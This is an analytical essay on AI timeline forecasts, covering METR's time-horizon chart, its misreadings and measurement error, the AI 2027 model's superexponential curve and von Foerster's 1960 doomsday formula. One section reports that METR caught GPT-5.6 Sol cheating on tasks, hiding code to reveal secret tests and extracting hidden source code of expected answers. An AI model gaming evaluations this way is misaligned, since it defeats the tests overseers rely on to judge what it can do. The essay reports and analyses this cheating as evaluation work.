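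Lifland argued that the team had already done that. A graph at the top of the supplement, and in the first post of his thread about it, showed his own forecast, Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's side by side. FutureSearch's median from the model was 2032, while the others' were 2027 or 2028. Even a reader who knows no statistics can see from this that informed people can use the same method and end up four or five years apart.

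Comparing the three forecasts was a good way to show how much the parameters matter. But all three used the team's own equations, so the gaps between them did not reflect uncertainty about the equations themselves. The graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo were sharing had only one curve.

### METR's chart and its readers

METR's simpler chart plots each AI system's time horizon against its release date. METR periodically adds new systems to its web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the chart keeps coming back into the news.

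By April 2026 the chart's audience went well beyond researchers. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or ending, and AI companies trying to beat each other's scores. The article calls the chart a Rorschach test. Optimists cite it as proof that artificial general intelligence is close, and people worried about safety cite it as proof that catastrophe is close. The article also mentions chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart does not measure whether the boom will last, how close general intelligence or catastrophe is, or whether AI can replace a department.

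METR staff have tried to correct misreadings of their graph. In February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* ran an article headed "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI", in which Sydney Von Arx of METR said that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson, who quotes Von Arx, also talked to METR employees, and afterwards expected AI to be more chaotic than sceptics believe and to matter less to the economy than most enthusiasts predict.

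METR had already published a list of misreadings by one of the paper's main authors, about nine months after the original paper. The first is that the time horizon is how long an AI can work on its own, when the AI usually finishes a task much faster than a person would. Even the New York Times article, which warns about misreadings, introduces the chart as an attempt to find out how long AI agents can work before getting stuck. It also says that agents complete tasks of the given length "reliably", though they succeed only half the time.

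An AI with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at only about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, but the figure is also misread to mean that a manager can hand it any shorter task. Suppose she gives it ten eight-hour tasks, which would take an employee 80 hours in all, and about five succeed. If the employee can check each result in half an hour, he spends 5 hours checking and 40 hours redoing the failures, so the AI saves 35 hours. If each check takes four hours, checking takes 40 hours and the AI saves nothing. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a 2026 discussion on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, makes a similar distinction between research, where a person looks at the result first, and products that go straight to customers. METR adds that some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

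People also apply the chart to work that METR didn't test. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus complained about social media posts that treated a result on software as a result on tasks in general, which the researchers had never claimed. When METR tried its method elsewhere, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI uses a computer by looking at the screen. An AI with a one-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds on those tasks. According to METR's list, one leading system's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

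Careful writers also make a subtler version of this mistake. In *the most important graph in ai right*, Todd explains that AI has not yet automated most office work because real jobs involve deciding what needs doing, coordinating with colleagues and working on projects that last for weeks. He then argues that the time-horizon graph suggests this is about to change. But the graph can support only the part of his argument about length. METR's tasks are self-contained and none requires working with other people, so an AI could get steadily better at longer tasks of this kind without getting much better at deciding what needs doing.

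People have also begun to treat the doubling time as evidence of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated figures for 2026, says that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year and that this suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, though its author expects growth to slow again. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) thinks METR's chart contributed a lot to the feeling that progress was accelerating, especially when it showed Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. METR's interval for that system ran from 5 to 66 hours, so he couldn't tell whether the acceleration was real.

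In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Nathan Witkin puts much of the blame on METR. In its own summary, METR said it measured "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", without mentioning the 50% success rate, and predicted agents that could do weeks of human software work "independently". Witkin also argues that METR could have led with a different result from the same paper. On the messier half of the tasks, the half most like real work, no system METR tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. He thinks a chart of that result would never have become famous. Like titotal, he thinks an appearance of rigour helped flawed research spread because it supported a story people already believed.

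The wording invited some of the misreadings, and METR could have avoided that without losing anything. But Witkin goes further and says that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. METR's list still defends a narrower claim, that the estimates are good enough to show how quickly AI has been improving at software and research tasks. The 30% figure also describes systems from early 2025 and before, so it doesn't show what newer ones can do on messy tasks.

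METR has since tried to measure some of what the chart left out. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's staff scored new tests designed by AI systems and considered none of them useful. But the best recent systems were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below" it a year earlier. The summary also misreports the doubling time in the original chart as four months, when it was about seven.

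In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the famous forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, the ratios are above 110. These gaps fit METR's warning that horizons vary enormously with the type of work. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the extrapolations Naam tests use a separate index of AI ability to estimate METR's horizon for each system.

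### Attention and belief

Nearly all of this is evidence of attention, and a million people can visit a website without any of them changing their minds about when AI will automate programming. The Rorschach comparison suggests that a chart could spread widely and still change very few minds, if people on each side see in it what they already believed.

Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that people changed their beliefs. titotal has seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027*, which suggests that they believed it, but doesn't show whether the equations or the story convinced them. One participant in the online discussion said the technical analysis had never carried much weight with them, but it did matter that these particular authors, who had a good record on AI, had these intuitions.

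In November 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a new METR report had moved many people towards earlier dates. For that report, which was separate from the time-horizon chart, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He did not say how many people had changed their minds, and said his own views had moved only slightly because he had made his large changes earlier.

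The clearest cases of a model changing someone's beliefs are the modellers themselves. Lifland says that Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 "in significant part because of our timelines model", and that the modelling first brought Lifland's own dates closer, before they moved slightly further away after the update. Their judgement had supplied many of the parameters, and Lifland admits that he probably did, to some extent, choose parameters that suited what he already believed. He also says that having so many free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecasts. But the change in Kokotajlo's median suggests that the model did more than reproduce his opinion. Working through the parts separately seems to have shown him that they did not add up to the date he had started with.

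METR's own researchers disagree about what the chart implies. When the New York Times reporter asked them in April 2026 how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would start that year, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

A survey of how much a model changes ordinary readers' beliefs would have to ask the same people for a date or a probability before and after they read about it. It would also need a comparison group that read something else in the same weeks, because new AI systems change people's forecasts too. Comparing participants who read only the story, only the supplement, or both would also show how much the equations add. Kokotajlo's case provides more evidence than any audience figure because it includes a date before, a date after and a stated cause. But he helped build the project around the model,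 so his reaction is a poor guide to how ordinary readers would respond.

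## Measurement error and guessed inputs

The AI Futures Model and many other forecasts start from METR's time horizons. Each dot on METR's chart condenses more than a thousand attempts at tasks into one number. A forecaster who uses that number inherits any errors in it and must also add inputs that nobody has measured.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The professionals METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average. If several succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For example, if two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. If nobody succeeds, or METR never asked anyone to try, a researcher estimates the time.

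Software then fits the success curve to the AI system's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family. From h, the 50% horizon, and β, the steepness of the curve, METR calculates the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, and β is about 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. If β were 1, it would be 3 hours.

The actual results are much less even than the smooth curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding or removing a few tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon a lot.

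To get an interval, METR resamples its data. The software draws task families at random, with some drawn more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. The interval shows how much the result might have changed if METR had picked different tasks of the same kind.

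### One AI system on two task suites

On the original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading system of late 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or about 1.8 to 21 hours. On the larger suite, METR estimated 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote of the earlier estimate that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

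The interval shrank mainly because the new suite has more long tasks. METR increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31, one fewer than before. Researchers estimated the other 26. Resampling treats all these times as exact, so some of the gain in precision comes from tasks whose lengths are uncertain.

Changing the tasks also changed the measured speed of progress. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though both figures come from mostly the same AI systems. METR considers the new task suite an improvement, and thinks its mix of difficulty probably differs slightly from the old one's.

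### Errors outside the interval

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of the strongest AI systems, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high. A rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR warns against relying on it.

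Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. Someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer to finish the task, but METR leaves such attempts out because people often fail for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting them raises horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

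The doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too, and the trend line shifts but keeps its slope. But the slope would change if the error grows with task length. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Tom Cunningham of METR similarly worries that if researchers consistently misjudge the lengths they estimate for long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

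The fitted curve can also be wrong. Until March 2026, METR's software penalized steep curves, which made every fit slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for the strongest systems, and removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for Opus 4.5 predate this correction.

Even the corrected curve can be distorted by failures on very short tasks. It predicts almost certain success on them, so when an AI system fails a few, the whole curve flattens. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the system's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record.

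METR still thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. It keeps most of its tasks private, and when it left out the public ones, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

Testing a different kind of work can change the estimate more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. A 50% horizon on these tasks would probably be no more than a few hours, although METR had measured 12 hours on its own suite for a system released in February. Within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs,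 but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's interval accounts for chance in the selection of tasks like its own, but not for these differences between kinds of work.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

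| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the scoring rule alone accounts for a difference of about 600 days of progress.

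Marking cheating attempts as failures can understate an AI system's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Marking them as successes gives credit for work the system didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five working years.

METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable for a safety assessment, but the conclusion can't be used as new evidence for the trend, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

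METR had already reached the limits of the suite in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, one of which was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. The much longer tasks in the November update should improve measurements at the top of the range, if METR has good data on how long those tasks take humans.

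### What the doubling time does to a date

METR's January table gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon: 88.6 days since 2024, 130.8 days since 2023, and 196.5 days since 2019. To see how much the choice matters, start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and calculate the wait until a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The number of doublings is

log2(167 × 60 / 320) = log2(31.3) ≈ 4.97

and multiplying it by each doubling time gives the middle row below. The other rows start from the two ends of Opus 4.5's interval.

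| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 88.6 days | At 130.8 days | At 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes | 5.88 | 521 days | 769 days | 1,156 days |
| 320 minutes | 4.97 | 440 days | 650 days | 976 days |
| 729 minutes | 3.78 | 335 days | 495 days | 743 days |

These calculations illustrate sensitivity and are not a forecast. They assume that one of the three rates will continue, and they use a starting value of 320 minutes, from before the March correction. Lowering that value by 20% would add about a third of a doubling, or one to two months.

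Moving from the fastest rate to the slowest adds about 540 days in the middle row, while moving from one end of the starting interval to the other changes the middle column by only about 275 days. All three rates come from the same chart and differ in how far back the line begins. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the other two rates. That interval reflects uncertainty about the tasks and can't be used to determine which years are the best guide to the future.

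*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* shows one forecaster facing this choice when Opus 4.5 still had the longest measured horizon. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent rate might have been faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. That forecast was still much closer to the slow trend, since a full year at 88.6 days per doubling would have given over 90 hours. Then Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

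Some of the recent speed may come from how the horizon scale works. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite. A trend that begins in 2024 therefore starts in the range where gains are easier, and its pace may not carry over to longer tasks.

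### Thresholds nobody has measured

Better measurements could narrow the range in that table, but a forecaster would still have to choose a target horizon. A working month is a convenient target, but nobody knows whether anything in particular happens when AI reaches it. To predict when coding will be fully automated, she has to decide what horizon an AI would need. In the original *AI 2027* model, one forecaster estimated the required horizon at 10 years and another at 1.5 months.

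At 167 hours a month, these are about 20,000 and 250 hours, which differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. Closing that gap would take 560 days at the fastest of METR's three rates and 1,242 at the slowest, though less if doublings get quicker over time, as that model allowed. The disagreement over this one guess is three times as large as the measurement error for Opus 4.5, whose 95% interval spans 2.1 doublings.

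Both guesses are defensible. If most large programming projects break down into pieces that take about a month, an AI that can do each piece may be able to do the whole project. But if METR's tidy tasks are much easier than real programming, an AI might need a very long horizon on them before it could replace a programmer. The two forecasters could agree about every result METR has published and still disagree about how long that horizon must be.

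A forecaster who enters a horizon of "10 years" is guessing the value of a quantity that nobody has fully defined. As of March 2026, no task in METR's suite takes longer than 30 hours. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the project with no help at all. METR says there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves going back and forth with a person.

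Other inputs can matter just as much. In the later AI Futures Model, changing one guessed parameter, which sets how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Inputs held fixed

The original *AI 2027* model started every run from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so the true value could easily have been 7.5 or 30 minutes. The simulation left out this uncertainty, which amounts to one doubling either way.

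How much fixing the starting horizon narrows the result depends on the other inputs. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges for the starting horizon and the threshold are both a factor of two, or one doubling, each way. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their combined range is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 doublings each way. Fixing the starting horizon would cut this to 1, making her interval almost 30% too narrow. But if her range for the threshold is a factor of ten each way, or 3.3 doublings, the combined range is √(3.3² + 1²), or just under 3.5 doublings, and fixing the starting horizon hardly changes it.

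The fixed 15 minutes was probably a minor flaw in that model, given how far apart the two forecasters' thresholds were. Fixing the threshold at 1.5 months or at 10 years would have been a much more serious flaw, because it would have hidden the uncertainty in the model's least certain input.

### Inputs that move together

A simulation that draws each input separately assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose AI has either four or six doublings to go, and each takes either four or six months, with even odds on both. The total wait is the product of the two numbers, so its spread depends on how they are correlated. If six doublings always come with the four-month pace, and four with the six-month pace, the wait is 24 months in both cases, but if six always comes with six and four with four, it is either 16 or 36 months.

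| How the inputs are related | 16 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| More doublings always come with slower ones | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| More doublings always come with quicker ones | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The odds for each input are the same in every row, but the forecaster gets a single date with certainty in one row and even odds on two dates 20 months apart in another.

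Errors in METR's starting horizon and its recent doubling time are correlated. If Opus 4.5's true horizon is 729 minutes and the older systems' horizons are right, fewer doublings remain, and each takes less time because the recent trend must be steeper than METR's line. Sampling the two inputs independently ignores this correlation and makes the forecast interval too narrow.

The guessed threshold may have the opposite effect. AI companies train their systems heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's tasks are of this kind. If that training raises scores faster than it raises ability at real work, the horizon will double quickly, but AI will need a longer horizon before it can automate coding. Drawing the doubling time and the threshold separately would then make the interval too wide.

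Modellers can build such links into the simulation, as Davidson did when he excluded combinations that could not occur together. But they rarely have data on how strong a link is, so they usually have to guess that too.

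## The choice of curve

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* whose title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

N(t) = K / (t0 − t)^k

where N is the population in year t. Their best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t0 = 2026.87. As t approaches t0, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population becomes infinite.

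The curve was typically within about 7% of the estimates over a period in which it rose 28-fold. The exact day, 13 November, deserved much less trust, because it came from the decimals in 2026.87 and the margin of error on t0 was five and a half years either way. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe that the population would become infinite and used the equation to get attention.

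The formula assumes that cooperation speeds up population growth. If each person adds to the population at a constant rate, growth is exponential. If crowding lowers that rate, the population levels off, as a fruit fly population does in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's group argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster per person. With k close to 1, doubling the population doubles the growth rate per person, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

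The curve gives a population of 2.7 billion for 1958, and the next doubling, due in 1992, came roughly on time. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), thinks the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s and began to fail around 1993. The following doubling, to 10.8 billion, was due at the end of 2009. It may never come, because the population is now a little over 8 billion and the United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports.

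Origo attributes the growth to medicine, hygiene and better food, which kept more children alive. As fewer children died, and as contraception and city life spread, families had fewer children. The 24 estimates could not have revealed this, because they recorded only how many people there were. In *1960*, written years before he worked on *AI 2027*, Alexander (2019) treats the slowdown as the end of a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. He suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers.

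The curve von Foerster's group used doubles fewer than five times over the nearly 2,000 years covered by their data, then infinitely many times in the next 68. The group thought their extrapolation was modest because it went only 4% beyond the data, which is about right if measured in years.

### Each doubling 10% shorter

The first *AI 2027* timelines forecast used a curve from the same family. The team assigned a probability of roughly 40–45% to superexponential growth in the time horizon, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They described this rule in words, and titotal worked out the equation.

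If the first doubling takes T0, the second takes 0.9 × T0, the third 0.81 × T0, and so on. The time for n doublings is

T0 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = T0 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed T0/0.1. The team's central value for T0 was 4.5 months, which puts infinity 45 months away. Solving for n and substituting it into H = H0 × 2^n gives the horizon after t months:

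H(t) = H0 / (1 − t/45)^6.58

This is von Foerster's formula with k = 6.58 instead of 0.99. With the higher value, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, compared with 50% less in his version, but the curve still reaches infinity on a fixed date. The table compares this curve with steady doubling, both starting from a 15-minute horizon at 80% success.

| Doublings | Horizon | Each 10% shorter | Each 4.5 months |
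|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 months | 45 months |
| 16 | 16,384 hours | 37 months | 72 months |
| 30 | 268 million hours | 43 months | 135 months |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 months | Never |

These figures leave out any acceleration from AI doing AI research, which the model added separately.

Beyond 45 months the formula gives meaningless results. When titotal entered the year 2030, the answer was negative and included the square root of a negative number. titotal accepted that this did not rule out the curve, because the model stops using the curve once the horizon reaches the forecaster's threshold. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) did not object to a model producing nonsense after a singularity.

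They are right that a curve can be useful for three years and useless in the fourth, but this curve's approach to infinity also affects the earlier dates. The horizon grows from one year to ten in about three and a half months on this curve, compared with 15 months at a steady pace. Lifland's threshold was ten years, so his runs used that part of the curve.

titotal later asked what could cause such jumps. With the central values, the horizon would go from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change much. AI speeding up its own development can't be the explanation, since the model counts that elsewhere. This objection has most force far beyond the thresholds that Lifland and Jurkovic chose, but it also applies in a milder form to the step from one year to ten.

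### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. Such an AI could do essentially nothing, yet the most common date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The change adds almost 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would delay the superhuman coder by more than 13 years. On the 10% curve, they delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months, because all the doublings must fit into 45 months. The median moved much further than the peak because more than half of the runs used other curves, on which the extra doublings cause a longer delay.

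thezvi agreed that the test had found a fault, since a much weaker AI should take much longer to reach the goal. He explained it by the purpose of the model, which was to look forward from 2025. Nobody would expect the acceleration to begin while AI could manage only a fraction of a second of work, and he suggested blocking it until the horizon reaches at least some minutes. With the starting value fixed at 15 minutes, he thought, the fault made no difference to the published forecast.

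No forecaster believed the 15-nanosecond figure, but the test still shows which inputs set the date in the real forecast. In steady exponential growth, the starting horizon and the threshold affect the date in proportion to the doublings they add. On the 10% curve, their effect shrinks as the curve approaches infinity, and the date depends mostly on the first doubling time and the 10%.

The team allowed for uncertainty in the first doubling time, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the date when the horizon becomes infinite between 25 and 90 months away. But the first version used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. titotal called this crazy, because the number was among the most influential in the model and the team had not explained it. The next table shows how other values would change the wait for a ten-year horizon, or 20,000 working hours, from the same starting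 point.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Wait for a ten-year horizon | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 109 months | Never |
| The same | 73 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% shorter | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% shorter | 28 months | 30 months |

The graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo shared used the 15% in the last row. A member of the team later explained that they had chosen this value so that the superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the right time for the story.

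Lifland's updated version allowed the percentage to vary. thezvi agreed that nearly every parameter should have more uncertainty, and pointed out that this would make both very early and very late dates more likely. He read the original forecast as representing uncertainty by mixing different types of curve.

When a forecast mixes curves, more uncertainty about the doubling time can make the median date earlier, as one reader of titotal's critique noticed. Suppose 45% of the runs are superexponential and finish first, 45% are exponential, and the remaining 10% are slower than both. The overall median then falls about a tenth of the way into the exponential runs, counting from the fastest. If the doubling time in those runs has an 80% range of 3.5 to 6 months, the median wait for a ten-year horizon is about 57 months. Widening the range to 2.5 to 9 months shortens the wait to about 41 months.

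### Why longer tasks might get easier

The best argument for superexponential growth is that a system able to work well for a year has already solved most of the problems of working for two years. It can plan, keep track of what it has done and notice when something has gone wrong. thezvi thinks this is clearly true of people, apart from ageing and changes of heart, which don't affect AI in the same way. He expects accumulating errors to be the main obstacle for AI, and that obstacle disappears if a system can recover from its errors.

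A small example shows how this could produce an infinite horizon. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake about once every ten hours of work, and fails the task if it doesn't recover. If it recovers from 80% of mistakes, it makes a fatal one about every 50 hours, and its horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is 50 × ln 2, or about 35 hours. The horizon is 69 hours at 90% recovery, 139 hours at 95%, and infinite at 100%. If recovery improves by five percentage points a year, the horizon first doubles in two years, doubles again in one, and becomes infinite a year later.

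Suppose instead that progress each year halves the share of mistakes the AI can't recover from. The horizon then doubles every year and never becomes infinite. The AI gets better at recovering in both cases, so choosing the curve requires knowing how the recovery rate changes over time. The general argument doesn't include that information.

*AI 2027* suggested that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, and that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each of those longer stretches contains about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the estimate matches the 10% rule. titotal doubted the estimate because there are many more tutorials and examples for short tasks than for long ones, and current AI systems learn from huge numbers of examples. titotal suggested that an amateur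 can do a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job needs somebody with years of experience.

Lifland replied that the argument is stronger for very long tasks. He thought going from 100 years to 1,000 was much easier than going from one day to ten, but he was less sure about going from one week to ten. In his update, growth therefore had about a 90% chance of becoming superexponential at some point, but in most of those runs it started as exponential and changed later. titotal saw no reason for a curve to bend like this. thezvi noted that much of the 90% applied only at very long horizons, where it had little effect on the date. Lifland also reported that someone who was very confident that successive doublings do not get easier, but accepted the rest of the model, would still give more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, compared with 25–40% in his own models.

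The team had two other arguments from recent history. One was that companies had begun releasing AI systems sooner after training them, about seven months later for GPT-4 and one month later for Grok 3. titotal pointed out that this means progress has been slower than the chart suggests, not faster. If the older systems existed seven months before their release and the newer ones only one month before, the true dates are further apart than the release dates. The team dropped the argument, and thezvi agreed with titotal.

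The other was that METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, half the long-run figure. titotal thought that training AI to carry out long tasks could have caused a temporary jump, or a lasting move to a faster but steady pace. A forecaster who started from the recent speed would then be wrong about the long-term trend. thezvi objected that looking for a long-term trend already assumes there is one, when the disagreement is about whether growth keeps accelerating. He considered all three possibilities open, though he thought it very unlikely that the gains from this kind of training were nearly exhausted. A faster recent pace fits all three, so it gives little support to the 10% rule in particular.

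Finally, some people argue that growth will eventually become superexponential because an AI that can do anything a person can do, given the same time, should be able to match people on tasks of any length. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, calls this a good argument. The *AI 2027* team mentioned it without fully endorsing it, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so even an AI that matched them at every length could have a finite horizon.

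*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a measure that compares AI with people by finding the task length at which their success rates cross. For Claude Opus 4.5, that length is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If properly motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks as the people METR timed, it falls to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI catches up with people moves only from early to late 2026. So someone can accept that the horizon becomes infinite under this definition and still not know when AI could replace a company's programmers.

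### Six curves through the same points

titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points METR had published by then. Each had three adjustable parameters, and both started from a horizon of 9.5 minutes. One followed the *AI 2027* rule, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later one 8.4% shorter. In the other, the logarithm of the horizon followed a quadratic, so growth kept speeding up but never reached infinity. Both fitted the points closely, and better than the curves the team had used. By 2030 the first had become infinite, and the second gave a horizon of a few months.

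Lifland agreed that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary" and that the model should ideally include several. But if growth was superexponential, he intuitively found titotal's quadratic less plausible than the team's curve. thezvi accepted that curves that look the same now can lead to radically different futures and thought the forecast had probably understated this uncertainty.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and calculated when they would reach the two thresholds for a superhuman coder, Jurkovic's 1.5 months and Lifland's ten years.

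| Curve | Story | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster superexponential | Doublings shrink by 20%; the earliest data don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential | Jurkovic's central values, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The pace of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadratic | Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
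| METR's trend | The long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal did not endorse any of the six or claim that they were equally likely. Most of them assume that current trends continue, that superhuman coding is possible soon and that METR's horizon is a reasonable measure of progress. The top two now look wrong. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours at 50% success, and 1.5 months at 80% success is a far harder target. That leaves the other four, whose dates for the lower threshold run from 2027 to never.

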